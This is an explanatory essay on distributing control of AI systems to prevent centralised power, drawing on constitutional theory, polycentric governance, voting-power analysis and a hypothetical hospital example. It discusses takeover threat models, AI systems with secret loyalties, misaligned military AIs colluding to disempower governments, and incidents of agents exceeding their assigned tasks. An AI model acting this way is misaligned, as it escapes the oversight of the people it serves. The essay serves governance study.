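# Distributed decision-making as a safeguard against centralised control of AI systems

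## What it means to distribute control of an AI system

Distributed decision-making, as an AI safeguard, is the proposal that no single person, organisation, software component or AI should have the final say over what a powerful AI system does. It belongs to AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions around AI, but takes most of its ideas from constitutional theory and political economy. Its supporters worry about centralised control, in which one party directs a very capable system and nobody else can stop, correct or replace that party.

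Distributing control of AI has support even among the companies it would constrain. OpenAI wrote in a 2026 plan, quoted by the news site ThePrint, that it does not want to "see power concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". Such a statement alone is little evidence that power is distributed, because power can appear widely spread while one party still holds it.

### Two forms of centralised control

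*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, describes an extreme form of centralised control in which AI gives a single actor or small group enough power to severely disempower most people, and the resulting order entrenches itself until nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Stead and Hobbs point out that, in the past, heads of state relied on generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn against them, and company leaders relied on boards and executives. Loyal AI systems could do that work instead.

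*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, a pseudonym, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will control the future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Most of the risk comes from scenarios that involve a head of government. Scenarios that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because a company would have to overcome its own government. The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the reasons behind them matter more than the numbers.

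In the other form, the AI itself makes the decisions. "Loss of control" usually refers to this form, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, enough disruption can make people lose control even if no AI gains it. The loss can also be gradual. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence as machines replace them in work, government and culture, without any AI making a coordinated grab for power. On a smaller scale, AI agents have already exceeded their instructions. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), a personal essay on an OpenAI blog, cites the recent incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI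 models, in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had neither anticipated nor authorised.

A safeguard against one form of centralised control can make the other worse. A perfectly obedient AI would not seize power for itself, but it would be an ideal tool for a small group seeking power. Giving one trusted team the only emergency switch protects against a runaway system but gives others a reason to try to take over the team. Spreading AI among rivals also has limits. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) considers American and Chinese military AIs that are both severely misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend. Even if those goals differ, the two systems may cooperate to disempower both governments. A person who uses AI to seize power also has to trust the system with force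 while keeping few other people to monitor it.

### Madison and the Ostroms

Distributing control to prevent its abuse is an idea much older than computers. In 1788 the New York *Independent Journal* printed *The Federalist 51*, an essay defending the proposed United States Constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both claimed it, though internal evidence points to Madison. *The Federalist 51* argues that when written limits are not enough to keep the branches of a government in their places, the government's internal structure must do so. Each department should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little part as possible in appointing the members of the others and should not depend on them for their pay. Each also needs the legal means and the personal motives to resist encroachment: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Madison doubted that an absolute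 veto would protect the executive enough, because the holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

Madison added two safeguards outside the structure of government. The first is a large society, with so many interests and sects that a majority will seldom combine for an unjust purpose. The second is the government's dependence on the people, which he called the primary control, with the internal checks as "auxiliary precautions". The modern proposal resembles this only loosely. Madison relied on the different interests of citizens, whereas the AI version also requires several objectives inside the system. It is also far from clear what would serve the function of ambition in a software component.

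The other source of the idea is the work of the political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren proposed studying the overlapping local governments of American metropolitan areas as polycentric systems, which have many formally independent centres of decision-making. Reformers regarded these governments as chaos and wanted to merge them. Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972) defined a polycentric political system more precisely, as one in which many officials and bodies hold limited, relatively autonomous powers to determine, enforce and alter legal relationships, and none has an ultimate monopoly on legitimate force, as one office or body does in a monocentric system.

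Ostrom argued that metropolitan government can stay polycentric only if no single set of decision makers gains dominance over all the decision-making structures, and that a formal division of offices is not enough to ensure this. He did not assume that polycentric systems work well. To be efficient, their units must match the scale of the problems they handle, cooperate where that benefits them all, and have some further arrangement for settling conflicts. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested part of this in the 1970s by studying policing in Indianapolis, Chicago, St Louis and other cities. They found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods across several indicators. This is good evidence against the assumption that having many centres is wasteful, but it does not show that they can withstand someone who sets out to capture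 them, which is the harder requirement in the case of AI.

An early application to AI came from the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, opens with Madison's remark that if men were angels, they would need no government. It argues that civilisation as a whole has no utility function (a single measure to maximise), and that no designed one would clearly serve human happiness better. Ball also starts from Madison but warns against taking him for a radical decentraliser. The American founders borrowed their images from Newton's solar system, where moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun. They wanted to prevent only excessive concentration of power, and how much is excessive varies from one decision to the next.

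### The terms, applied to a hospital

In a hypothetical example, a regional hospital authority runs a large city hospital and three small ones in outlying towns, and it uses an AI system to allocate intensive-care beds. Five bodies have a say in how the system works: the authority itself, the vendor that built the system, a doctors' board, a patients' council and an outside auditor. The system's three objectives are to save lives, provide equal access and limit cost.

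*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) treats a decision as the selection of one option from a set, given some information, and counts whatever makes that selection as a decider, whether it is a person, a fixed rule, a neural network or an AI agent. Shared control requires a slightly wider definition. Here, a *decider* is any person, body, component or AI that can settle, block or alter a given decision. The doctors' board, for example, is a decider if it can overturn the system's choice of patient for tonight's last free bed. The paper also distinguishes who decides from who may change the decider. The vendor may have no say over tonight's bed but still be able to ship an update that changes how the system ranks every patient from tomorrow.

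Whatever decides an outcome may have no right to do so. *The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) calls the procedure that actually selects an outcome the "operative decision locus", and treats whether the people affected authorised that procedure as a separate question. In a hospital, for example, the locus may be a default setting that nobody remembers choosing.

An *aggregator* is anything that turns several inputs into one decision, such as a software module that merges rankings from the five bodies into a single admission list. Hospitals had aggregators long before AI. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (2023), which applies Elinor Ostrom's framework for analysing institutions to clinical AI, describes a clinical decision as a mixture of individual, team, patient and institutional elements, in proportions that vary by case.

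*Decisive authority* is the power to fix an outcome whatever the other deciders want. The hospital authority has it over the number of beds if it can close a ward against the objections of the other four bodies. Stead and Hobbs, following the sociologist Max Weber, define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist; decisive authority is that ability applied to a single decision. A *veto* is weaker, since it would let the patients' council stop a new admission rule but not write one.

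Objectives are *incommensurable* when there is no common scale on which to set a gain in one against a loss in another. Perhaps nobody can state how much longer a journey rural patients should accept for one additional life saved in the city. Philosophers dispute how deep such cases go, but engineers have a standard way around them, which is *scalar reduction* (also called scalarisation): replace the several objectives with one number and maximise or minimise that. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car. At every time step its planner compares candidate paths by a cost of the form

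J = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄ + w₅c₅

where the c terms measure how badly a path does on safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy efficiency, and the w terms are weights for their relative importance. The planner takes the path with the lowest J. It has no way to register that two paths might be good in ways that resist comparison.

Finally, *external dependence* is a system's continuing need for information, permission or labour from parties it does not control. The bed system is externally dependent as long as a nurse must physically move the patient and can refuse.

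### Three levels

Decision-making can be distributed among the components or agents of one system, the people and bodies of one organisation, or multiple companies and states. Distributing it at one level does not by itself distribute it at the others.

*The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) describes an experiment inside a single system. Agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, choose whether to keep control individually or delegate it to a centre. At each transition, delegates whom a centre has exploited leave first, which serves as the check on bad centres. The centres then decide whether to continue, the remaining delegates decide whether to stay, and free agents may volunteer to found a new centre. Although there can be many centres, all the agents follow one set of rules, which the experimenters wrote. A commercial system made of many agents can have the same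 structure, with the company writing the rules.

The hospital's five bodies operate mostly at the level of the organisation, although the vendor and the auditor come from outside. Control can still be centralised at a higher level. If every region in the country buys its bed system from the same vendor, one update changes intensive care everywhere, however well each region's council and doctors' board do their work.

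At the widest level, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three increasingly distributed forms of governance. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and sets the rules alone. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment and are bound by a common framework. Polycentric governance has no central authority and develops from what independent participants adopt, such as shared methods for proving an agent's identity. Competition also disperses control somewhat among the leading AI companies. In June 2026 Cotra judged Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to be within a few months of one another in capability, but a burst of AI-driven AI research at one company could end that balance.

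*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats certain advanced AI systems as a fourth societal actor beside people, the state and enterprises, and proposes checks and balances among all four. Its claim does not depend on machine personhood, but on what such systems already do, such as screening job applicants and deciding loan applications with little human involvement. This approach usefully includes the AI among the parties that might come to dominate, but it leaves designers with the difficult question of whether the AI should help check the other parties or only be checked by them.

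### Why the three conditions need each other

Under the proposal, a powerful AI system should answer to several decision-makers, each with real power over some of what it does. Its objectives should stay separate, so that nobody can settle every conflict among them in advance by choosing a formula. After deployment, it should still need information, permission or labour from parties it does not control. If any of these conditions is missing, the other two lose most of their effect.

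Having several deciders does little to distribute control if one party combines their outputs. Suppose the five hospital bodies vote on a new admission rule, and the vendor's software gives the vendor's vote a weight of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. The vendor then has decisive authority, because the other four votes add up to only 0.4.

An honest count would not be enough if someone else controlled the objectives. Suppose the authority must choose between two plans for the winter, and all five bodies agree on each plan's scores, which run from 0 to 1, with a cheaper plan scoring higher on cost. The numbers, like the hospital, are invented.

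| Plan | Lives saved | Equal access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the beds in the city | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Keep beds in the towns | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With weights of 0.5 for lives, 0.3 for access and 0.2 for cost, pooling scores 0.73 and keeping the town beds scores 0.77. With weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, pooling scores 0.82 and keeping the beds scores 0.72. Pooling scores higher whenever a tenth of the weight on lives plus three tenths of the weight on cost exceeds half the weight on access. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides the plan without having to falsify a score or overrule a vote, and the bodies that accept the total can dispute little except the arithmetic.

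Both protections end once the system no longer needs anyone outside it. At first the bed system relies on doctors to enter diagnoses, nurses to move patients and the auditor to renew its licence. Over some years, it might come to read the monitors directly, machines might take over the transfers, and the authority might let the vendor certify its own product. The doctors' board could still meet and vote against an allocation, but the allocation would go ahead anyway. Kulveit and colleagues argue similarly that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive. Ball applies the argument to the state, which has always needed soldiers who would obey and workers whose wages it could tax. Machines could supply both the force and the revenue, and elections might still continue.

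Dependence also offers no protection unless the other conditions are met. If a hospital cannot run its beds without one vendor, that vendor can dictate terms. The dependence has to be on several parties that are free to refuse for different reasons.

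## Which decisions to distribute and which to leave in one hand

Sharing a decision takes time, and some decisions cannot wait. If the hospital authority convened its five bodies whenever a bed came free, patients would die while waiting for a decision. A designer therefore has to know which decisions the case against a single decider applies to.

### The argument in four premises

The argument runs as follows:

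1. Any single decider may make mistakes, fall under someone else's control or have bad intentions.
2. AI multiplies what that decider can do.
3. At that scale, a mistake or an abuse may be irreversible.
4. Having several deciders lowers the risk.

If all four premises hold, no one party should have decisive authority over a powerful AI system.

A lone decider can fail, and the danger grows when nobody can remove them. Davis (2026), in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?*, describes technology companies whose ownership structures almost guarantee the founder permanent, uncontested control. At SpaceX, for example, nobody but Elon Musk can dismiss him. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reports that Amodei is deeply uncomfortable with the "overnight" and accidental concentration of power in the AI industry. A decider may also lose control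 without noticing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn of AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so the official head of an organisation might be giving orders to a system that serves someone else. Committees fail in these ways too, so one decider's fallibility is a reason to add more only if adding them lowers the risk.

AI increases what a decision-maker can do, but control depends on how large that increase is relative to everyone else's. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country today earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. A project that ran millions of superintelligent systems could upset that balance, especially if a few people had exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities, or to an AI workforce that could replace human helpers. Wider access would have the opposite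 effect. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines citizens using AI agents to compare politicians' statements with the evidence and with their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. Hadshar, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, favoured ensuring that several branches of government have the best AI systems. A legislature with much weaker AI than the executive might keep all its formal powers but be unable to understand the actions it was supposed to check.

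Some decisions are harder to reverse than others. The hospital can withdraw a bad admission rule next week, although it cannot bring back a patient who died under it. A group that has used AI to take over a country's army controls the means others would use to remove it. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could be just as permanent, even if no single person or group were responsible, because decision-makers who resist replacing people with AI would eventually lose their positions to those who do not.

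Having several deciders lowers the risk if a dangerous action needs the consent of more than one of them, because one rogue cannot then act alone. If each can act alone, having more of them raises the risk. Suppose that each holder of an AI system has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster with it. With one holder, the chance of a disaster is 0.01%. With 10,000 independent holders, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. People use "decentralisation" both for sharing authority over one system, which leaves nobody able to decide alone, and for handing out copies, which gives each holder decisive authority over a copy.

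### How a few people might take control

In November 2026, the research organisation Forethought published estimates by nonplus that give a 23% chance of control by fewer than 25 people. In these estimates, the two largest routes to that outcome are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company.

The estimate assumes superintelligence this century and reliable AI. If the joint probability of these assumptions is one half, futures where both hold contribute about 11.5% to the total risk, and the remaining futures add whatever risk they carry. Assuming reliable AI also excludes takeover by the AI itself. The ranking of the routes is more useful to a designer than these rough percentages. If most of the risk involves heads of government, giving one of them control of every AI company would guard against the smaller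 danger while increasing the larger one.

The 8% figure for company leaders depends on governments stopping any company that becomes too powerful, but it is less certain that they would. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives and President Trump signed at the White House in September 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. It takes away none of the government's powers, but it suggests that the government may learn of trouble late.

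Waiting to distribute control over AI could leave it too late, according to an analysis Cotra published in June 2026. Defending against AI increasingly requires AI, for example to patch software, detect fraud or stop drones. While the leading companies are only months apart, their systems can be used to defend against one another. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, the same gap in time would become a much larger gap in ability. As a hypothetical example, if research ran at twenty times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. Every other AI might then be useless against the leader's, and the public would have to rely on the leading company's AI for protection from that same AI.

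From there, Cotra sees two ways for the company to overpower a state. It could sell the army and police a system trained to obey the company, in effect staffing the government with double agents. Or it could keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten even the American military. The disagreement with the 8% estimate is mostly about speed. A government can restrain a company if it acts while the gap is still small, but a fast enough burst of research would leave little time to act.

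Cotra doubts that regulators could keep several companies level, and a tighter race would leave less room for safety work, which raises the risk that AI itself takes over. She prefers to make companies let anyone buy every model they use internally, and train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. Both measures would need a third party to verify compliance. The sales rule narrows the gap without requiring another competitor, but it also gives more people access to stronger models. Training models to obey the law protects people only as long as nobody has captured the lawmakers. One reader, Linch, replied that partial or full nationalisation is more likely, with the executive branch largely controlling the goals of the most advanced AIs and when companies may release them.

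### The case for many AIs

Advocates of many AIs see concentrated power as the main danger and competition as much of the remedy. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that nothing in the technology forces a monopoly, because users can switch between language models with almost no difficulty. Operating systems, by contrast, lock users in because so many other people and programs depend on them. Naam thinks several companies with closed models are far less risky than one, and that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, reduce the risk further. Wide access also helps the people who defend websites and infrastructure, and it lets developers use their AIs to check those of other developers.

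*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) traces centralisation to the goal of autonomous general intelligence. If success means a machine that works without people, developers can best demonstrate it by putting more resources into the machine and involving fewer people. The paper cites the billion dollars that Microsoft invested in GPT-3, an early large language model, through OpenAI and its staff of about 150. It estimates that this was roughly as much money per staff member as the Soviet planning agency Gosplan directed in 1975. The paper also called the pursuit of autonomous general intelligence unproductive. Later progress has made that judgement outdated, but the point about how few people direct the money does not depend on it.

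There is also a moral argument for distributing decisions. In a 2025 paper that compares social progress to sewing a "polychrome quilt", Joel Leibo and co-authors reject the assumption that rational people would agree on a single ethics given enough discussion. If disagreement is permanent, an AI with one set of values imposes some people's values on everyone else. They would let communities adapt AI systems to their own norms, under polycentric governance. *The value of moral diversity* adds that fewer value systems are likely to shape the future when power is concentrated. Diversity among the powerful allows moral trade, in which each side gives way on what matters less to it. It also plausibly improves reflection, but it has drawbacks too.

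A world of many AIs still needs a way to keep them from fighting and to stop one from absorbing the rest. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, makes the most concrete proposal in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, comparing each AI to a *kami*, a Shinto spirit that belongs to one river or forest and has no ambition to manage the next. Designers would have to build in that restraint through caps on resources, expiry dates, pacts against expansion and fresh democratic approval for any wider role. The AIs would deal with one another under shared rules, and a national system would step in only when a city's system could not solve a problem.

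Tang's evidence comes from public deliberation in Taiwan. In one case, 447 citizens met in 44 online groups to discuss deepfake investment scams. Their final package won over 85% support across party lines, and the legal amendments passed within months. This is encouraging evidence that large groups can settle a contested policy quickly, but it doesn't test whether a resource cap would contain a system far more capable than the people enforcing it.

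### The case for central control, and the replies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a *singleton*. The best argument for one is that independent powers cannot solve some problems. Each may want to be careful but race anyway, because it expects to lose if it alone holds back. A singleton could end the race and enforce a ban on everyone. Bostrom later argued that such enforcement might become necessary if an invention let small groups cause mass destruction.

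Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in effect that AI will be such an invention. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they call for an aggressive policy response. If they are right, having ten careful developers gives no protection against a careless eleventh. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an institution that fits this view, a multinational consortium that alone could develop advanced AI while its member states enforced a moratorium on everyone else.

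Bostrom accepted that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad. But his definition of a singleton does not require a single ruler. A democratic world government would qualify, and a consortium could give each member state a veto. One can therefore want only one project to build the most dangerous systems and still insist that several parties share its decisions.

Naam responds to concerns about misuse by arguing that every technology has caused damage and that the proposed remedies risk totalitarianism. His argument is most convincing for software, where defenders can repair the flaws they find, and less convincing where attacks are easy and defence is slow. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Bensinger and colleagues believe something very close to that, so the two sides disagree much more about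 what AI will be able to do than about the value of liberty.

Centralising control in a single project ends the race only if every serious rival joins or submits. Otherwise the project becomes one more competitor, and control of it becomes worth fighting over. Pluralists have to answer Cotra's point that close competition leaves less time for safety work. Tang's shared rules would help only if the fastest developers had reason to follow them.

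The hardest objection for pluralists is that nobody may be able to halt a system with many holders. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) distinguishes an accountability gap, where nobody can identify a responsible party, from an incapacitation gap, where the responsible party is known but cannot alter the running system. Its clearest precedent is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that kept running after a court sentenced its co-founder to more than five years in prison. AI is moving in this direction. Volunteers' machines across the internet have already trained a 72-billion-parameter model, and Hu and Rong call it the "No-Off Problem" when no single party can halt a model that many have trained together.

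Hu and Rong would answer by building limits into the technical infrastructure, so that they apply whether or not anyone obeys an order. This gives decision-making power to whoever designs the infrastructure, so Hu and Rong require the arrangement to be legitimate, transparent and open to challenge, and to leave nobody under another's arbitrary power. The objection is strongest against systems that can't be recalled once they spread. Five bodies that share authority over one hospital system can still switch it off, but nobody can take back the release of a model's weights, however freely people may use the model afterwards.

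Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* takes a middle position. It criticises plans to give authority to "affected communities" because such communities have no clear boundaries and the people who attend the meetings are usually activists, academics and professionals. It would instead rely on bodies with limited remits. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, an insurer could charge them more, and a procurement officer could decline to buy the tools. States or groups of states would remain responsible for securing the most advanced models' weights and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The checks by licensing bodies, insurers and procurement officers apply to the use of AI and would leave a handful of companies in control of its production. The paper's guiding rule, that governance should go where the knowledge is, becomes harder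 to defend if AI can move that knowledge elsewhere.

### When local knowledge can travel

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because much useful knowledge is specific to particular times and places, and no central authority can collect it. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models what happens to this argument when AI can collect and process far more of such knowledge.

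Take a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. The parties first settle who owns the cafés. Each then makes an investment that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average of what it would add over every order in which the parties could join. The two managers cannot do business without headquarters. In three of the six possible orders, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what that manager can produce alone. In one order, headquarters is there but the other manager is not, and in two, both are. The manager's incentive to invest is therefore

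⅓ × (value added to the full group) + ⅙ × (value added with headquarters only) + ½ × (value added alone).

Let *v* be the extra value of the manager's investment when the manager and headquarters run that manager's café. Let λ, which is at least 1, be the factor by which running both cafés together multiplies *v*. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the share of *v* that the manager can achieve alone. The full-group term is the same whoever owns the cafés. The rest comes to λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns them and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if the managers do. Central ownership gives the managers the stronger incentive when

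λ > 1 + 3α.

It strengthens headquarters' incentive in any case, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. If a manager can achieve a fifth of the value alone, coordination must raise the value by more than 60% to meet the condition.

Hayek's argument applies when only the local manager can have the local knowledge and a café earns nothing without it. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, it can run only one of them with one manager's cooperation, so λ no longer affects the result. The managers then do better as owners, while headquarters' incentive is the same either way. Local ownership therefore produces more, however large the gains from coordination might have been.

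AI changes this first by turning local knowledge into records and models that headquarters can own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to Walmart, whose head office can learn from detailed sales data things that only a shopkeeper once knew. Once such knowledge can be transferred with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

AI also allows headquarters to process more. Suppose there are N managers, but headquarters can coordinate only K of their sites. If the managers are alike, central ownership is more productive when

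λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For the authority's four hospitals, with α at 0.2, the threshold for λ is 5.33 if the authority can coordinate one hospital, 2.67 for two, 1.78 for three and 1.33 for all four. If coordination doubled the value of local effort, central ownership would meet the condition once the authority could coordinate three. Central ownership might still be the better choice below the threshold, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

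Some historical evidence fits the model, though it mostly predates modern AI and has other possible causes. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that favour local control: rare cases on which AI has little data, decisions that must be made faster than a signal can travel, and laws or professional licences that require a human decision. Headquarters' own knowledge may also become easier to send out, which would help local decision-makers.

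Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that some knowledge cannot be passed on to a central decision-maker. A bank manager who senses that a borrower is hiding something could not list the cues behind that impression, and any dataset already reflects someone's choice of what to record. This argument is risky, since driving was once a standard example of such knowledge and cars now drive themselves. A better argument is that some knowledge does not exist until someone acts. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record, and the company learned otherwise only by selling the Walkman. More processing power does not supply the result of an experiment nobody has run, and a single decision-maker will usually run fewer kinds of experiment than many competing ones.

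Even if the model is right, safety from abuse is a separate reason to share control. The model covers only how much the parties produce together. It has no term for the chance that headquarters uses its power against the managers or makes an error that nobody can undo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that central control raises output by 5% a year but carries a 0.5% yearly chance of destroying the next fifty years of output. The expected loss is a quarter of a year's output, five times the gain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that the political danger depends less on centralisation than on how power is held to account. Their result does imply, however, that keeping control dispersed for safety will mean giving up more output. When local decision-makers had the best information, their better decisions made up for some of the output lost by dispersing control. As that advantage shrinks, defenders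 of dispersed control will have to justify the lost output on grounds of safety, which will be easier for some decisions than for others.

### Sorting the decisions

A designer can sort decisions in four steps.

1. **Reversibility.** Ask what it would take to undo a mistake, and whether the people who would have to undo it would still have the power to. If they would not, require joint consent.
2. **Speed.** Compare the harm from waiting with the harm from a wrong choice. If waiting is worse, let one party act within limits that the others have set in advance, and have them review the result. If the decision is both urgent and irreversible, that party should take only the step that keeps the most options open.
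3. **Stakes.** Count everyone the decision will affect, including each time software repeats it. A doctor's choice affects one bed, but the same choice written into a ranking rule affects every patient in the region. Leave decisions with low stakes and reversible results in one hand.
4. **Knowledge.** Include the people who learn from doing the work and bear its results, at the most local level that can handle the problem. They may also have interests of their own, such as protecting their jobs, so knowledge earns them a say but not automatically the final one.

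The levels can coexist, as they do in Valencia's irrigation system. Farmers' associations share out the water within each canal, and a tribunal that has met every Thursday for at least five centuries settles disputes between them. The table applies the four steps to the hospital.

| Decision | Can a mistake be undone? | Time available | Stakes | Who holds the knowledge | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
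| Give tonight's last bed to one patient | Partly; a later transfer may come too late | Minutes | One or two lives | Doctor on duty | Doctor on duty; the doctors' board reviews cases afterwards |
| Move nurses between hospitals for a week | Yes | Hours | Low | Ward managers | The authority |
| Suspend the AI system after a fault | Yes, by restarting it | Minutes | High | Whoever notices the fault | Any one of the five bodies; staff then allocate beds by hand |
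| Change how the system ranks patients | The rule, yes; harm to patients, no | Weeks | Every patient in the region | Doctors and patients | Authority, doctors' board and patients' council together |
| Install a routine update | Usually, if the old version still works | Days | Every patient in the region | Vendor and auditor | Vendor and doctors' board together, after the auditor's tests |
| Close a small town's intensive-care ward | Hardly; the staff will leave | Months | High for one town | Authority on cost; patients on journeys | Authority, doctors' board and patients' council together |
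| Let the vendor certify its own system | Hardly; outside expertise fades | Months | High and lasting | Auditor | All the bodies except the vendor |

Deciding which patient gets a hospital's last bed is the hardest case, because a wrong choice can kill. One doctor should still decide, since a delay can also kill and one doctor's mistake is not repeated at other hospitals. The other bodies take part earlier, when they agree on the rule that the doctor applies.

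The choice of which decisions to distribute also has high stakes. A vendor that could label its own updates "urgent" would soon label most of them that way, and could then make changes that would have failed a vote. The party that would receive sole authority in an emergency should therefore not be the one to declare it, or should lose that authority after a few hours unless another body confirms it.

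## Finding out who actually decides

A plan for who should decide doesn't show who actually does. Someone who isn't on the organisation chart may hold the password, and the committee at the top may be unable to carry out its own decisions. An audit therefore starts with the decisions and traces them back to whoever can carry them out or block them.

### The audit in five steps

1. List the consequential decisions. For an AI system these include at least the decisions to train it, deploy it, change its objective, grant it permissions, update it and shut it down. List routine and emergency versions separately if they follow different rules.
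2. For each decision, write down who can start it, block it, alter it and reverse it. Ask for evidence, such as a contract, an access list or a log entry from the last occasion. Farzulla counts permissions, control of the agenda, vetoes, default rules and the right to deploy models as evidence of actual control, but not as evidence that anyone consented to it.
3. Look for a party whose consent alone suffices. Suppose everyone else refuses. If the decision still goes ahead, that party has decisive authority. Then suppose that only this party refuses. If the decision cannot go ahead, the party has a veto.
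4. Look behind each decider. Find out who appoints them, pays them and can dismiss them, who chooses the options they see, and whose advice they rely on.
5. Rehearse a refusal. Ask someone with a veto to use it on a harmless change, then record how long it took to work and whether it held.

In the hospital example, the first three steps might produce this table.

| Decision | Who can start it | Who can block it | Who can alter it | Who can reverse it | Whose consent alone suffices |
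|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new version | Vendor | Nobody | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Deploy it on the wards | Authority | Doctors' board | Authority and doctors' board | Authority | Nobody's |
| Change the weights on lives, access and cost | Vendor's engineers | Nobody | Vendor's engineers | Vendor's engineers | Vendor |
| Let the system write to patient records | Authority's IT manager | Nobody | IT manager | IT manager | IT manager |
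| Install an update | Vendor | Doctors' board, unless the vendor calls it urgent | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, if urgent |
| Shut the system down | Any of the five bodies | Nobody | Nobody | Authority, by restarting it | Any of the five bodies |

The hospital's written rules require the authority, the doctors' board and the patients' council to agree on the weights. But only the vendor's engineers can edit the configuration file that holds the weights, so the vendor can change them without the three bodies' agreement. The IT manager is also a decider, though nobody had recognised this. Such surprises seem to be common. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 82% of organisations found AI agents running that nobody had approved, though the figure is rough and the survey was done for a company that sells control tools.

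One party's consent should sometimes be enough. For example, any of the five bodies should be able to shut the system down. But if the authority can restart it by itself, a shutdown by the patients' council lasts only as long as the authority allows.

A veto is also useless if its holder learns of the problem too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in May 2026, engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents under evaluation, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. For each veto, the auditor should therefore ask what would alert its holder and how soon.

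### Measuring voting power

When deciders have different numbers of votes, those numbers can be a poor guide to their power. The *Banzhaf power index* measures how often each decider's votes could change the outcome. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, used it in the 1960s to criticise weighted voting in local government.

To calculate it, list every group of deciders with enough votes to pass a motion. A member is critical to a group if the group would fall short without that member. If decider *i* is critical to cᵢ groups, and there are *n* deciders, then the index is

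βᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

Suppose the hospital authority has 50 votes, the vendor 49 and the patients' council 1, and a motion needs 51.

| Group that can pass a motion | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and vendor | 99 | Authority, vendor |
| Authority and patients' council | 51 | Authority, patients' council |
| All three | 100 | Authority |

The authority is critical three times, and the vendor and the council once each. Their shares of the power are 60%, 20% and 20%, so the vendor's 49 votes give it no more power than the council's single vote. The authority has a veto but needs one of the others to pass a decision. If the council transferred its vote to the authority, the authority's share would rise to 100%.

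In the 1960s, the six members of the county board in Nassau, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass it. The other three could never change the result, so even the member with 21 votes had no power.

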